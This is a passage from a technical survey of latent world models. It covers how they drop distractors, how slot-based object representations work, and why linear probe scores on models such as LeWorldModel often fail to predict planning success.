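where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The task model has to predict the reward from s⁺. A second reward predictor works from s⁻, and the distractor model trains to make that predictor fail. Without a further constraint, the distractor model could satisfy both conditions by encoding nothing and leaving the whole image to the task model. Fu and colleagues therefore also require it to reconstruct the full image by itself. The policy sees only s⁺, so the vase should be readable from s⁻ but not from the part the agent uses. A probe on s⁺ alone would make the whole model look as if it had lost the vase.

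Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, also keep all the content but divide it into four groups, according to whether the agent can control it and whether it affects reward. They start from a pretrained world model whose image encoder stays fixed. Small networks re-encode its output into the four groups, and only two of the groups feed the reward predictor.

To test the separation, Jha and colleagues rendered the same episodes twice, changing only the background. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the resulting change in the latent state fell in the two groups meant to be irrelevant to reward, compared with 44% and 46% for the original encoder's output divided into parts of the same size. About a quarter of the change in the latent state still reached the reward-relevant groups. The researchers did not test whether reward-relevant content stays out of the other two groups, and their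 loss does not penalise it for being there.

TD-MPC2 learns from the same signals as TD-MPC and has no separate place for irrelevant content such as the vase. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) applies a similar idea to DreamerV3. Its RSSM learns from reward, value, the end-of-episode flag and the agent's previous action. Burchi and Timofte also trained a decoder on the latent states but stopped its gradient, so it shows what the states contain without affecting them.

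On standard control tasks with plain backgrounds, this decoder reproduced the whole image. That is good evidence that the latent state encodes the agent's pose, which changes from frame to frame, but weak evidence that it encodes a fixed background, because a decoder can learn to draw the same floor without information from the latent state. When Burchi and Timofte replaced the backgrounds with videos of driving cars, the decoder drew the agent's body in front of a blurred or single-colour background.

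The weight of the representation loss also affected which details the model kept. With a weight of 0.2, the floor and the agent's shadow sometimes lost detail even on the plain tasks, so Burchi and Timofte chose 0.05. Without batch normalisation, which rescales values within each batch, some tasks failed entirely because the encoder collapsed, the extreme case of dropping objects.

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) filters the image before it reaches the encoder. A small network predicts from the previous latent state which patches to keep, and the decoder reconstructs only those. A penalty on the number of patches kept would, on its own, lead the network to hide everything, so the model is also trained to predict the agent's last action from the change between frames. An approaching ball that the agent has not yet touched helps little with that prediction, so the network has to learn from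 the reward to keep it.

### Probing for the distractors

Decoded images show what is missing but don't measure it. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes for objects that had no effect on the task. Its model, LeWAM, encodes each frame as a vector of 384 numbers. It learns to predict later and earlier latent states, the action that connects two frames, and the next action of a human demonstrator. It uses neither reward nor pixels as a training target, so it treats content as irrelevant when that content doesn't help predict motion or actions.

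The experiments used six simulated robot tasks with added distractors. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the distractors were a dot moving along a smooth curve and a bar sliding along the top edge. In the other five tasks, they were two wobbling grey boxes, larger than the objects the robot had to handle. Ridge regressions predicted the positions of the robot, the task objects and the distractors on held-out episodes. The table gives the mean R² over the six tasks, with negative scores counted as 0.

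| Model | Trained to predict | Task state | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | the image | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| RecWAM | the next frame's image tokens, and actions | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| LeWorldModel | the next latent state | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| LeWAM | latent states in both directions, and actions | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Probes trained on shuffled targets scored zero or below for every model, so LeWAM's distractor score is no better than the control. LeWAM did retain some information about the distractors on two tasks, where the correlations between predicted and true positions were 0.20 and 0.16, or at most 4% of the variance.

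The decoded predictions agree with the probe results. Hegde and colleagues froze LeWAM and trained a separate decoder. They then gave the model three frames and had it predict five more using the true actions. In PushT, the block appeared in the right place but its rotation was blurred, and the distractors were almost entirely missing. In Lift, where a robot arm picks up an object, the boxes were either missing or in the wrong place. The researchers attribute the misplaced boxes to the decoder filling in what it had often seen in training.

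The action-prediction loss doesn't explain why LeWAM dropped the distractors, because LeWorldModel has no such loss and dropped them too. The results don't show that latent prediction always removes distractors. The dot's path was regular, so a model could have predicted it, and the contrastive method of Nguyen and colleagues would favour keeping it. Without a score for an untrained encoder, it isn't clear whether training removed the distractors or the encoder never represented them linearly.

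Dreamer averaged 0.19, but most of that came from Lift, where it scored 0.81. It scored 0.23 on a task of hanging a tool and 0.07 or lower on the other four. A reconstruction loss evidently doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover the position of a large moving box. The representation loss may have reduced content that the prior couldn't predict, or the model may have encoded the position nonlinearly.

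### Whether dropping objects helps

The control results with video backgrounds strongly favour dropping distractors. Over 20 tasks, Burchi and Timofte measured these mean scores, out of a possible 1,000 per task:

| Agent | Plain background | Video background |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 739.6 | 83.6 |
| MuDreamer | 784.7 | 517.0 |
| Random actions | – | 47.9 |

With driving videos as backgrounds, DreamerV3's decoder reproduced details of the scenes but lost the agent's body. Fu and colleagues give evidence that the cause is limited capacity. They trained half-size, standard and double-size versions of Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run. On a plain background, size made little difference. On a complex background, all three did much worse, though larger models did better than smaller ones. The task required the same information on both backgrounds, so the complex one must have taken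 up much of the models' capacity.

A model trained with reconstruction can therefore lose the object the agent needs. In Cup Catch, the agent has to swing a ball into a cup. Like the ball in Breakout, this one is too small to affect a pixel loss much. DreamerV3 scored 957.1 on a plain background and 27.9 on a video background, close to the random agent's 31.5. MuDreamer scored 930.8 and 904.5 on the same backgrounds.

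Decoder-free training doesn't generally solve the problem of small objects. Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) point out in *Make the Pertinent Salient* that small objects contribute little to decoder-free losses too. They keep Dreamer's decoder but have it reconstruct only the parts of the image that a researcher has marked as relevant, such as the robot arm and the object it handles. With exact masks from the simulator, they report that this method performs about as well with distractions as Dreamer does without them. The method requires someone to decide in advance which objects matter, which they consider easy in robotics and hard in Atari games.

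Dropping distractors isn't sufficient for good control either. In the robot tasks of Hegde and colleagues, LeWorldModel with an added policy dropped the distractors and performed very poorly. RecWAM kept them, and its policy did only slightly worse than a policy trained on the same demonstrations without a world model. LeWAM matched that reference policy. RecWAM and LeWAM also had the highest scores on task state, which suggests that keeping task-relevant objects mattered more in these tests than removing distractors.

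Value-based filtering also depends on the agent getting rewards. In a task where the agent swings a pole upright and balances it, MuDreamer scored 794.4 with video backgrounds when the reward was continuous. When the reward came only for success, it scored 0.0 with video backgrounds and 582.0 with a plain background. Until the first success, the model can't learn from reward or value that the pole matters more than the passing cars.

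A model that has filtered out an object also can't use it in a new task. If a designer later adds a penalty for breaking the vase, but the encoder gives the same latent state whether or not the vase is there, no policy trained on those states can learn to walk around it, so the encoder has to be retrained. Jha and colleagues kept the irrelevant content in separate groups, and their planner improved most when the background or the object to be moved had changed. Its mean score on six modified tasks was 0.307, against 0.246 for the original model, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. It scored lower than the original model on all three tasks with a new maze layout, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

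## Slot-based models: reading properties object by object

The models covered so far encode a whole scene in one vector or one grid of patches, so a probe has to find each object's properties within that shared representation. Slot-based models divide the latent state into several vectors, called slots, and training encourages each slot to describe one object. A probe can then read a ball's colour from the ball's slot, once the researcher knows which slot that is.

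### How slot attention works

Most of these models use slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) presented in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. An image encoder first produces a grid of feature vectors x₁ to x_N, one for each region of the image. The model draws K starting slots at random from a single learned distribution, then repeats four steps, three times in the original experiments:

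1. Compare every feature with every slot. The score is Mᵢₖ = k(xᵢ)·q(sₖ)/√D, where k and q are learned linear maps into D dimensions.
2. Divide each feature among the slots, in shares that sum to 1: aᵢₖ = exp(Mᵢₖ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ).
3. For each slot, average the features according to its shares: uₖ = Σᵢ aᵢₖ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢₖ, where v is another learned linear map.
4. Update each slot from its old value and this average, using a small recurrent network and then an MLP. All slots share the same weights.

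The slots compete in step 2 because each feature's weights sum to 1 over the slots. An attentive probe's weights sum to 1 over the tokens instead, so several queries could all concentrate on the same token. If a patch of a red cube scores 2 with slot 3 and 0 with slots 1 and 2, slot 3 gets 79% of the patch and the others get about 11% each. Slot 3 then moves towards the cube's features, which tends to raise its scores on the cube's other patches in the next round.

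The model trains without labels by decoding each slot separately into a picture and a mask, using the masks to combine the pictures into one image, and minimizing the reconstruction error. Researchers often check the masks with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two groupings of the pixels and is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. On synthetic images of three to six simple solids, slot attention reached an ARI of 0.988 on the foreground pixels. A version that produced the slots with an MLP, in a fixed order, reached 0.604.

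The decoder also affects what a probe can find in a slot. According to *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026), a decoder that works from the slot alone forces the slot to encode absolute position. The slots in that paper's own method don't vary with position, so a position probe on them would fail, even though each slot's shares of the patches still show where the object is.

### Matching slots to objects

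Because the slots start from random values, the same ball may end up in slot 1 for one image and slot 3 for the next. The labels have no natural order either, so a researcher has to match each prediction to a label before computing any score.

Take a scene with a red cube, a blue ball and a green cone at horizontal positions 1, 4 and 9. A probe reads one position from each of three slots. The table gives the squared error for every possible pairing:

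| | Cube (at 1) | Ball (at 4) | Cone (at 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1, prediction 5 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Slot 2, prediction 8 | 49 | 16 | 1 |
| Slot 3, prediction 3 | 4 | 1 | 36 |

Pairing the slots with the objects in the order listed gives a total error of 68. Pairing each slot with its nearest object doesn't work, because the ball is nearest to both slot 1 and slot 3, which leaves the cube out. The best complete assignment pairs slot 1 with the ball, slot 2 with the cone and slot 3 with the cube, for a total error of 6. There are only six possible assignments here, but with seven slots and seven objects there are 5,040. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from 1955, finds the assignment with the lowest total error without trying them all.

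This procedure, called loss matching, uses the correct answers to choose the pairs, which can inflate a score. If three objects have random positions between 0 and 10, a probe that ignores the image and always predicts 2.5, 5 and 7.5 gets an R² of 0.5 after matching. A probe that predicts every object from a single vector can exploit this, but one that reads slots one at a time can't easily do so, because it applies the same function to every slot and would give the same answer for all of them if they held no information. Mask matching avoids the problem by pairing a slot with the object whose outline its mask best overlaps, but it needs a mask for every slot.

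### Slots against a single vector

*Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (Dittadi, Papa and colleagues, 2021) is the first large comparison of slots with a single vector covered here. The researchers trained slot attention and three other object-centric models on five sets of synthetic images, with VAEs as the single-vector baseline. They trained 250 models, counting repeated runs. Four of the image sets had labels for properties such as colour, shape, size and position. The researchers trained linear probes and MLP probes with up to three hidden layers on 10,000 images to predict all of an object's properties at once.

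The probes usually read the properties accurately from slots and less accurately from the VAEs, though the gap was sometimes small. Several of the VAEs' good scores were also less impressive than they looked, because a constant prediction already did well after matching. Dittadi and colleagues included that baseline for this reason, and they conclude that the VAE's vector contains the information in a less accessible form.

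The probes may explain part of the gap. A linear probe on slots applies the same weights to every slot. The VAE probe's input and output are both K times larger, so with seven slots it has 49 times as many weights to fit from the same images. But larger probes often did little better on the VAEs, so a lack of probe capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The baselines also didn't include an untrained encoder, so we don't know how much of the slots' advantage comes from training.

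Dittadi and colleagues then changed the images without retraining the object-centric models. In one set of tests, they gave a single object a new colour, texture or shape. The models generally still separated the objects, and the probes predicted the properties of the unchanged objects about as well as before. The probes often did much worse on the changed object, and retraining them on the altered images brought no clear improvement, so the slot itself had lost information about that object.

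Changes to the whole scene had more varied effects. Covering part of the image with a grey square or adding more objects than the models had seen in training barely affected segmentation, but cropping and enlarging the image often made it much worse. Scores for object properties fell in many of these tests, and retraining the probes recovered only a little of the loss.

The study used still images in which each object's properties were independent of one another and of the other objects' properties. This removes the correlations that complicate probing in Pong. But still images leave out everything that takes several frames to see, such as velocity, contact and mass. Later work on slots in video has studied some of these properties, mostly by measuring performance on a task that depends on the objects.

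### Readouts from observed and predicted slots

*SlotFormer* (Wu, Dvornik and colleagues, 2022) trains a transformer to predict future slots. A slot-attention model first encodes each video frame into slots, starting from the previous frame's slots so that each slot tends to stay with its object. The transformer takes the slots of several frames and predicts the next set, which it uses as input for the next step. Training compares ten steps of these predictions with the slots of the real frames.

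Three tests used the predicted slots. Physion has simulated videos of objects that fall, roll, slide or collide, and the readout has to predict whether a red object will touch a yellow one. CLEVRER pairs videos of simple objects colliding with written questions, some about what will happen next. PHYRE is a set of two-dimensional puzzles in which the player places a red ball so that two other objects touch.

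| Task | Fitted on | Without predicted slots | With predicted slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physion, accuracy | observed and predicted slots | 65.2% | 67.1% |
| CLEVRER, predictive questions fully correct | a question-answering network that reads predicted slots for these questions | 87.3% | 93.3% |
| PHYRE, puzzle score out of 100 | predicted slots | 80.7 | 82.0 |

The Physion readout avoids the matching problem because the order of the slots doesn't affect its result. It joins every pair of slots, passes each pair through one layer of weights, and keeps the largest outputs over all pairs and time steps. People scored 74.7% on the same task. Wu and colleagues don't report the spread between training runs for the 1.9-point gain, and the gain of 1.3 on PHYRE is about the size of the variation between the ten test splits. The CLEVRER gain is clearer. The baseline's question-answering network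 read slots from the observed frames, but the paper doesn't distinguish between training and testing when it describes how the network used predicted slots.

The transformer computes the predicted slots from the observed ones, so they add no information. The gains show that the transformer predicted part of the future in a form the readout could use. Training it on its own predictions mattered, since the gain on Physion fell from 1.9 points to 0.2 when it received the real slots as input at every training step.

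Predicted slots also differ from encoded ones in ways that affect a probe. A Physion readout fitted on the full 150-frame videos overfitted severely, apparently to errors that build up late in a rollout. Wu and colleagues therefore fitted it on the first 75 frames, of which the model observes 45 and predicts 30. In none of their three tests did they fit a readout on encoded slots alone and then apply it unchanged to predicted ones, which would be a harder test of transfer.

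*SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024), an agent for simulated robot tasks, does use a readout that way. Its reward predictor trains on slots encoded from real frames, and the agent then learns its behaviour from the rewards predicted on imagined slots. Two features of the design should help. Training pulls the predicted slots towards the encoded slots over several steps, whereas Dreamer's KL losses compare the two one step ahead. The image encoder also keeps learning during training, so its slots can adjust to situations that the initial random play never reached.

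| Success rate, average of four tasks | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD without slots | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the red object | 81.7% | 84.2% | 55.1% | 89.4% |
| Find the object that differs from the others | 33.1% | 17.3% | 6.9% | 74.6% |

SOLD's advantage is largest when the agent has to compare objects with one another. On two of the easier tasks, pushing and picking up a red block, DreamerV3 beat SOLD by more than ten points. These scores are for the whole agent. They suggest the reward predictor was accurate enough on imagined slots to be useful, but they don't measure its error there or show which object properties the slots kept.

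*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites SlotSSM, a 2024 model that replaces SlotFormer's transformer with a state-space model, as a further improvement in video prediction. *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, by Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), is the most direct recent test of slots in planning. Their planner works with predicted slots and needs no probe for colour or position. They kept the planner and the prediction model the same and changed only the slots, which came from successive training stages of an encoder called SlotContrast.

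On PushT, the block-pushing task, planning success had a correlation of 0.96 with the quality of the slots' masks, measured by foreground ARI. The slots came from different stages of training, so anything else that improves during training would also correlate with success. On a second task, moving a cube with a robot arm, success levelled off early. The researchers note that segmentation scores are less informative when the object that matters is small.

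Planning worked even with badly separated slots. An older encoder, VideoSAUR, split objects between slots and mixed them with the background, but still gave 74.7% success on PushT, compared with 84.7% for SlotContrast. Adding the robot's own position readings and also training the model to predict hidden slots from the others raised VideoSAUR's success rate to 85.3%. The same additions didn't meaningfully help SlotContrast. A high planning score therefore doesn't show that the slots are good, because the model may get the missing information from elsewhere.

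### Shared, missing and swapped objects

Slots can fail to correspond to objects in several ways, and a score averaged over objects doesn't distinguish them. In some CLEVRER videos, the encoder that Wu and colleagues used had seven slots for four objects and a background, so two slots were empty and nearly identical. When a new object entered, both empty slots attended to it, which left no slot free for the next one. That object wasn't represented until an earlier one left.

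The failure comes from the update rule. Two identical slots have identical scores for every feature, so they receive the same average and remain identical after the update. Wu and colleagues fixed this by adding a little random noise to the slots between frames, after which the encoder detected all the objects. Under loss matching, the original failure would give one object a low error, while its duplicate slot would be paired with the missing object and produce a large error. A researcher who saw only the average error might conclude that the slots encode position poorly.

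Slots can also respond to the wrong features of an image. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Shepherding Slots to Objects*, designed their method to keep background noise from interfering with the slots. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, attribute slot models' poor representation of contours and shapes to oversensitivity to low-level features.

An identity swap is harder to detect. Suppose the cube at 1 passes behind the ball at 4 and comes out at 7, while the ball moves to 2. If the slots have swapped objects, the cube's old slot now gives 2 and the ball's old slot gives 7. Matching slots to objects afresh in each frame misses the swap and gives an error of zero, because some slot still gives each object's correct position. Keeping the assignment from the first frame reveals the swap, with a squared error of 25 for each object. The swap would matter to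 a planner that has to track the cube.

None of the scores above measures slot swaps after an occlusion separately from other errors. To help prevent swaps, Wu and colleagues designed SlotFormer so that each frame's slots start from those of the previous frame, and the transformer predicts changes to the existing slots, which preserves their order. In one encouraging example, a sphere was largely hidden in the last observed frame, and the transformer used earlier frames to predict its motion. Nazirjonov and colleagues computed the mask scores over whole videos, which penalises a slot that changes objects, but these scores combine swaps with every other segmentation error.

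Dittadi and colleagues found that colour was generally readable from slots, but their labels didn't include mass, and the SlotFormer tests didn't measure it either. Slots might encode mass less well, because it shows only in how objects move, while colour affects the reconstruction loss directly. Even colour isn't always captured. On PHYRE, the encoder usually missed pale balls on a white background because their pixels produced too little error, and Wu and colleagues had to make the background black. Probing the slots could also miss mass information that the model uses, since SlotFormer's transformer could infer mass from past collisions and use it to predict motion without ever writing it into a slot. S4WM similarly kept its memory of the maze outside the vector that its probe read.

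### Whether pretrained encoders make slots unnecessary

Early slot models learned their image features from scratch, but later ones often build on a large pretrained encoder. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes one example, DINOSAUR, which reconstructs the features of the pretrained image encoder DINO instead of the image itself. The performance of such models may therefore come mostly from the pretrained features, with the slots adding little.

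Nazirjonov and colleagues provide the best evidence for that view. They compared their slot model with DINO-WM, which plans directly on the patch features of a pretrained encoder, and with LeWorldModel, which learns everything from its own training videos and reduces each frame to one vector. When the appearance of objects changed, the slot model kept the highest success rates, DINO-WM dropped moderately, and LeWorldModel failed badly. In the cube task, both models with pretrained features stayed close to their normal success rates. The researchers therefore attribute most of the robustness to the pretrained features. The slot model's small advantage on PushT may not come from slots, since it used DINOv3 features and DINO-WM used the older DINOv2. All the models failed when an object's shape changed, which also changes how it moves on contact.

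Slots also have drawbacks that a grid of patches avoids. The survey *World Models* (2026) points out that the computation needed to model interactions between every pair of objects grows with the square of the number of objects. Going from seven slots to 50 raises the number of pairs from 21 to 1,225. The survey also points out that slots assume a scene divides cleanly into objects. Smoke, water or a pile of sand may not divide this way.

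Keeping slots could help if pretrained features don't separate individual objects. *Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping* (2025) hypothesises that self-supervised encoders organise features by meaning, so two identical mugs would have similar features and a probe would need another way to tell them apart. A patch grid can also spread one object's properties across many patches, as V-JEPA 2 does with the direction of motion. Removing the slots from SOLD cut its success on the comparison tasks from 74.6% to 6.9%, which also supports keeping them. But SOLD learned from pixels, and its version without slots used an ordinary convolutional encoder, so the experiment doesn't show what slots would add to pretrained features.

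A fair comparison also has to control for the size of the representations. DINOv2 describes an image with 256 vectors of 384 numbers, while the slot model built on it in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) uses seven vectors of 256, about 55 times fewer numbers. That study tests the representations by answering questions about images, so it also compares them after enlarging the slot version or shrinking the DINOv2 version. A comparison of property probes would need the same control, along with a matching procedure that doesn't favour either representation.

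## LeWorldModel and similar planners: probe scores and planning success

LeWorldModel has already appeared as a baseline in two comparisons, where it dropped moving distractors and failed when objects changed appearance. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reports both probe scores and planning results for the model, and other researchers have since retrained it, so it is a good case for checking whether a latent state that probes read accurately also leads to good plans.

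### How the model trains and plans

The encoder is a small vision transformer that turns one frame into a latent state z of 192 numbers. The predictor, a second transformer, takes the latent states of up to three recent frames and the actions, and predicts the next latent state ẑ. Successive frames are five environment steps apart, so the predictor receives five actions at a time. Both networks train together on recorded images and actions, and the loss has two terms:

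- prediction: ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²
- regulariser: λ · (1/M) Σₘ T(hₘ)

The regulariser, called SIGReg, prevents collapse by pushing the latent states in a batch towards a standard normal distribution. A direct test of that in 192 dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg projects the latent states onto M = 1,024 random directions. Each direction gives a list h of single numbers, and T measures how far that list is from a standard normal distribution:

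T(h) = ∫ w(t) |(1/N) Σₙ exp(i·t·hₙ) − exp(−t²/2)|² dt

N is the length of the list, and w is a weighting function. If every frame had the same latent state, the average in the formula would have size 1 at every t. The normal distribution's term is 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 2, so T would stay large and training would move the latent states apart.

The trained model plans towards a goal image:

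1. Encode the current image, and encode the goal image as z_g.
2. Sample 300 action sequences, each 25 environment steps long.
3. Run the predictor along each sequence and compute the cost ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², where ẑ_H is the last predicted latent state.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, sample new ones around them, and repeat up to 30 times.
5. Carry out the resulting plan, encode the new image and plan again.

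PlaNet searched in a similar way but added up predicted rewards. LeWorldModel has no reward predictor, so the planner relies entirely on distance in the latent space. The loss doesn't train that distance to measure progress towards a goal.

### Probe scores in three environments

Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with two other planners that use latent distance. PLDM also trains its encoder from pixels, with a seven-term loss. DINO-WM trains only a predictor, on top of the frozen DINOv2 encoder. Besides PushT, the researchers used TwoRoom, where a dot moves between two rooms through a door, and OGBench-Cube (Cube), where a robot arm moves a cube. The table gives Pearson r for a linear probe, then an MLP probe.

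| Environment and property | DINO-WM | PLDM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, agent position | 0.824 / 0.999 | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.996 / 1.000 |
| PushT, agent position | 0.977 / 0.999 | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.974 / 0.998 |
| PushT, block position | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.986 / 0.999 |
| PushT, block angle | 0.979 / 0.995 | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.902 / 0.990 |
| Cube, cube position | 0.991 / 0.998 | 0.985 / 0.999 | 0.997 / 0.999 |
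| Cube, gripper position | 0.996 / 0.999 | 0.974 / 0.993 | 0.991 / 0.998 |
| Cube, gripper rotation (yaw) | 0.828 / 0.917 | 0.056 / 0.117 | 0.124 / 0.213 |
| Cube, cube rotation (yaw) | 0.176 / 0.304 | 0.061 / 0.106 | 0.062 / 0.164 |
| Cube, joint velocity | 0.763 / 0.852 | 0.115 / 0.536 | 0.095 / 0.386 |

All three models encode positions well. How well they encode rotation depends on the object. Probes easily recover the angle of the T-shaped block, but no probe recovers the cube's rotation well. If the cube's faces look alike, a quarter turn leaves the image unchanged, and no encoder could recover the angle. Probes on DINO-WM recover the gripper's rotation well, so the image does show it, but LeWorldModel lost most of it. When Maes and colleagues trained a separate decoder on LeWorldModel's predictions, the error in the decoded images was also in the gripper's angle.

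A probe can have a high Pearson r and still have large errors. On PushT, a linear probe on DINO-WM predicts the agent's position with an r of 0.977 but a mean squared error of 1.888. Probes that recover almost nothing have errors close to 1 in these tables, so the targets apparently have a variance of about 1. If so, this probe does worse than guessing the mean, because its predictions follow the true position with the wrong scale or offset. The tables include no untrained encoder as a control.

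These probe scores don't predict which model plans best. The success rates below are the published figures listed in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026).

| Success rate | TwoRoom | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 100% | 74% | 86% |
| PLDM | 97% | 78% | 65% |
| LeWorldModel | 87% | 96% | 74% |

In TwoRoom, DINO-WM has the lowest linear probe score and the highest success rate. Maes and colleagues noticed that LeWorldModel planned worse there than PLDM despite equally good probe scores, and suggested that the cause was the predictor or the planning procedure. In Cube, success depends only on the cube's final position, which a linear probe predicts best from LeWorldModel, yet DINO-WM succeeds more often. The gripper's rotation might explain this, since the arm must grasp the cube to move it.

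The planning procedure can affect success more than anything a probe measures. When Maes and colleagues ran LeWorldModel on PushT with four search methods, the sampling method above succeeded in 96% of episodes and plain gradient descent in 26%. Changing the search method doesn't change the encoder, so its probe scores would be the same in both cases.

### Position against velocity

LeWorldModel's encoder receives one frame at a time, so a probe for joint velocity can succeed only where speed correlates with pose in the recordings. The same correlation may explain DINO-WM's score of 0.852, because its encoder, DINOv2, also processes single images, although Maes and colleagues credit DINOv2's large-scale pretraining.

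Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested velocity more directly with DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel. They trained versions of each model on images and on the simulator's true state, using three simple control tasks. MLP probes with two hidden layers predicted each physical quantity from the latent state on held-out episodes. They divided each probe's error by the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets, so 0% is perfect and 100% means the probe has learned nothing from the latent state. This makes errors for positions in metres comparable with errors for velocities in radians per second.

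Position errors were between 0% and 7% in most conditions, whether the model trained on images or on states. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22% and were much larger for models trained on images. To test whether missing velocity caused the poor predictions, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained further models on CartPole, where a cart has to swing a pole upright, and fed in the true velocities along with the images. They also cut the visual input of two models from three frames to one. The table shows the velocity errors.

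| Model | True state | Images | Images and velocity | One frame | One frame and velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2.3% | 9.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.2% | 11.5% | 1.9% | 130.6% | 1.8% |
| LeWorldModel | 0.7% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 130.4% | 1.3% |

With one frame, the probes did worse than the shuffled control, as expected if a single image contains no velocity information. With three frames, the error is about 10%. If the error's spread shrinks in the same proportion, R² is about 0.99, which most probing studies would report as a success.

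Small errors can still matter when a model uses its own predictions as input. Giving TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel the true velocities made their predictions considerably more accurate but improved control little. LeWorldModel's return rose from 151 to 178, compared with 757 for the version trained on true states. DreamerV3 did worse with the velocities. The researchers suggest that this is partly because only its posterior received them, which could create a mismatch with the prior.

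Another experiment ruled out missing information as an explanation for planning failures. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's true state through zero to three layers of a fixed, invertible nonlinear function, so LeWorldModel's input always contained the full state, scrambled to varying degrees. With one layer, the position error was about 0.5% and the model solved the task. With two layers, the error exceeded 1.5% and the model failed. The version trained on images also failed, with an error slightly above 1%. An almost perfect position score may therefore not be good enough for planning. However, the scrambling also made the dynamics harder to learn, so the position error may be only a symptom of that difficulty.

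### An independent reproduction on TwoRoom

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt LeWorldModel from its paper and code and trained it four times on TwoRoom. A linear probe recovered the agent's position on 4,000 held-out frames with an R² of 0.9977. This corresponds to a Pearson r of 0.9988, slightly above the 0.996 that Maes and colleagues reported.

That score came from a model whose predictor had barely learned. Singh's early versions gave the predictor only one of the five actions between frames, and its training loss stopped improving after the first epoch. Singh then supplied all five actions and corrected the scaling of images and actions, which the released configuration files don't specify. The prediction loss on held-out data fell from 0.306 to 0.0086, but the probe's R² hardly changed, at 0.9971. An encoder can therefore record position almost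 perfectly even if the predictor hasn't learned how actions change it.

The probe's score also didn't reveal a fault in the test images. Singh had first measured planning in a simplified copy of TwoRoom with 32×32-pixel images, where every model did worse than random actions. The copy looked much like the original, but the latent states of its images were 25 times farther from the nearest training state than training states were from each other. The probe's R² stayed at 0.99 because Singh had tested it on the original images.

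Singh's finding on evaluation concerns the authors' released model, which stayed the same in all of these tests:

| Goal | Step limit | Success, out of 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The state 25 steps later in a recording | 50 | 84% |
| The state 100 steps later in a recording | 150 | 14% |
| The target position stored with the recording | 150 | 8% |

The first row follows the settings in the released code and comes close to the published 87%. Singh attributes the second row's settings to the paper's appendix. Another version of that appendix gives 50 steps and a goal 25 steps ahead, as the code does, so the appendix and the code may no longer conflict. The size of the difference still matters. Recordings are at most 101 frames long, so only those that ran to the limit contain a goal 100 steps ahead, and in 98.5% of these the script that made the recording had failed to reach its target.

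More accurate one-step prediction didn't reliably improve planning either. Singh measured each model's one-step error relative to assuming that nothing moves:

| Model | One-step error | Goal 25 ahead, 50 steps | Goal 100 ahead, 50 steps | Goal 100 ahead, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reproduction | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected reproduction | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
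| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For distant goals, the early reproduction did best by far, although it was the least accurate model. With 50 steps, the corrected reproduction and the released model finished farther from the goal on average than random actions did, because they overshot. The early reproduction also used one frame of history where the other two used three, so the difference in history length may explain these results. Each model was trained only once, and the 10-point gap between the corrected reproduction and the released model for near goals isn't statistically significant (p = 0.06).

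### Similar probe scores, very different success

Wang and colleagues compared variants of LeWorldModel that differed only in their training losses. One variant added a small network that predicts the action from two successive latent states. Their method, DA-LeWM, also added a network that predicts the recorded action from the current latent state and a later one. Both networks are discarded after training, so the planner works the same way for every variant.

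The probes were ridge regressions that read the simulator's state, the action between two latent states, and the action that leads towards a goal. A rank correlation measured planning more directly. For each of 30 pairs of start and goal, Wang and colleagues drew 64 random plans, ranked them by latent cost, and compared this with their ranking by true distance to the goal after running them in the simulator. A value of 1 means that both rankings agree completely. These are the results on PushT after one epoch of training:

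| Variant | State R² | Action R² | Goal-action R² | Rank correlation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| With action prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 92.7% |
| LeWorldModel without SIGReg | −6.14 | 0.14 | −0.67 | 0.03 | 2.0% |

The probes clearly detect the collapsed model in the last row. Among the other models, probe scores differ by at most 0.03, while planning success ranges from 49.3% to 92.7%.

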